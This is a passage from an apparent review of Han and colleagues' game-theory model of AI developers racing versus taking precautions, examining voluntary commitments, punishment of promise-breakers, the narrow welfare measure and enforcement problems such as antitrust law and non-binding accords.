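The 3 reflects the advantage of being careless. A careful developer gets half the prize against another careful one and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer that avoids disaster gets the whole prize against a careful one and half against another careless one, which is three times as much across the two cases. In the main examples *v* is 1.5, so when the risk is between 33% and 78%, developers race even though they would be better off being careful.

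Han and colleagues then let the two developers promise each other to take precautions. The promise binds them only if both make it. If one developer breaks the promise, the other can punish it by slowing it down, though this also slows the punisher somewhat. Alternatively, an outside institution can impose the punishment. The researchers simulated a population of 100 developers that copy successful strategies from each other.

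At low risk, most developers refused to promise to take precautions and openly skipped them. In the lower part of the range where racing hurts developers, the most successful ones made the promise, kept it and punished cheats. At higher risk, most took precautions without any promise. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers made the promise in order to break it. Punishment by an institution produced similar results, and a weaker punishment worked less well in the middle range.

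The two-firm example shows why this works. Each firm is offered a promise that binds only if both sign. At *s* = 8, a firm can expect 0 if it signs and −6 if it doesn't, so it signs, and the penalty makes it keep its promise. At *s* = 2, signing would leave it 6 worse off than not signing, so it refuses.

Han and colleagues consider that refusal desirable and warn that punishing every careless developer would hold back useful innovation. But their measure of social welfare includes only the developers' gains and losses. At *s* = 2 the two firms are willing to continue while everyone else suffers most of the 200 in harm. The conclusion that voluntary commitments lead to good outcomes in every scenario therefore holds only if a disaster hurts nobody outside the race. For harms like those in the table, a purely voluntary scheme would not cover the firms that most need a rule.

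The model also assumes that developers notice every breach and learn by copying whoever did well in earlier races. Real developers can hide some of their work, and could not learn from a race that ended in catastrophe. Han and colleagues analyse only two developers at a time, although they expect the same general results with more.

Their most important assumption is that someone will punish a broken promise. They suggest using legal contracts to enforce promises, but a contract between competitors to slow down could violate antitrust law. The White House accord of September 2026 is only "morally binding", in Trump's words. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did, it faced criticism but no penalty that slowed it down.
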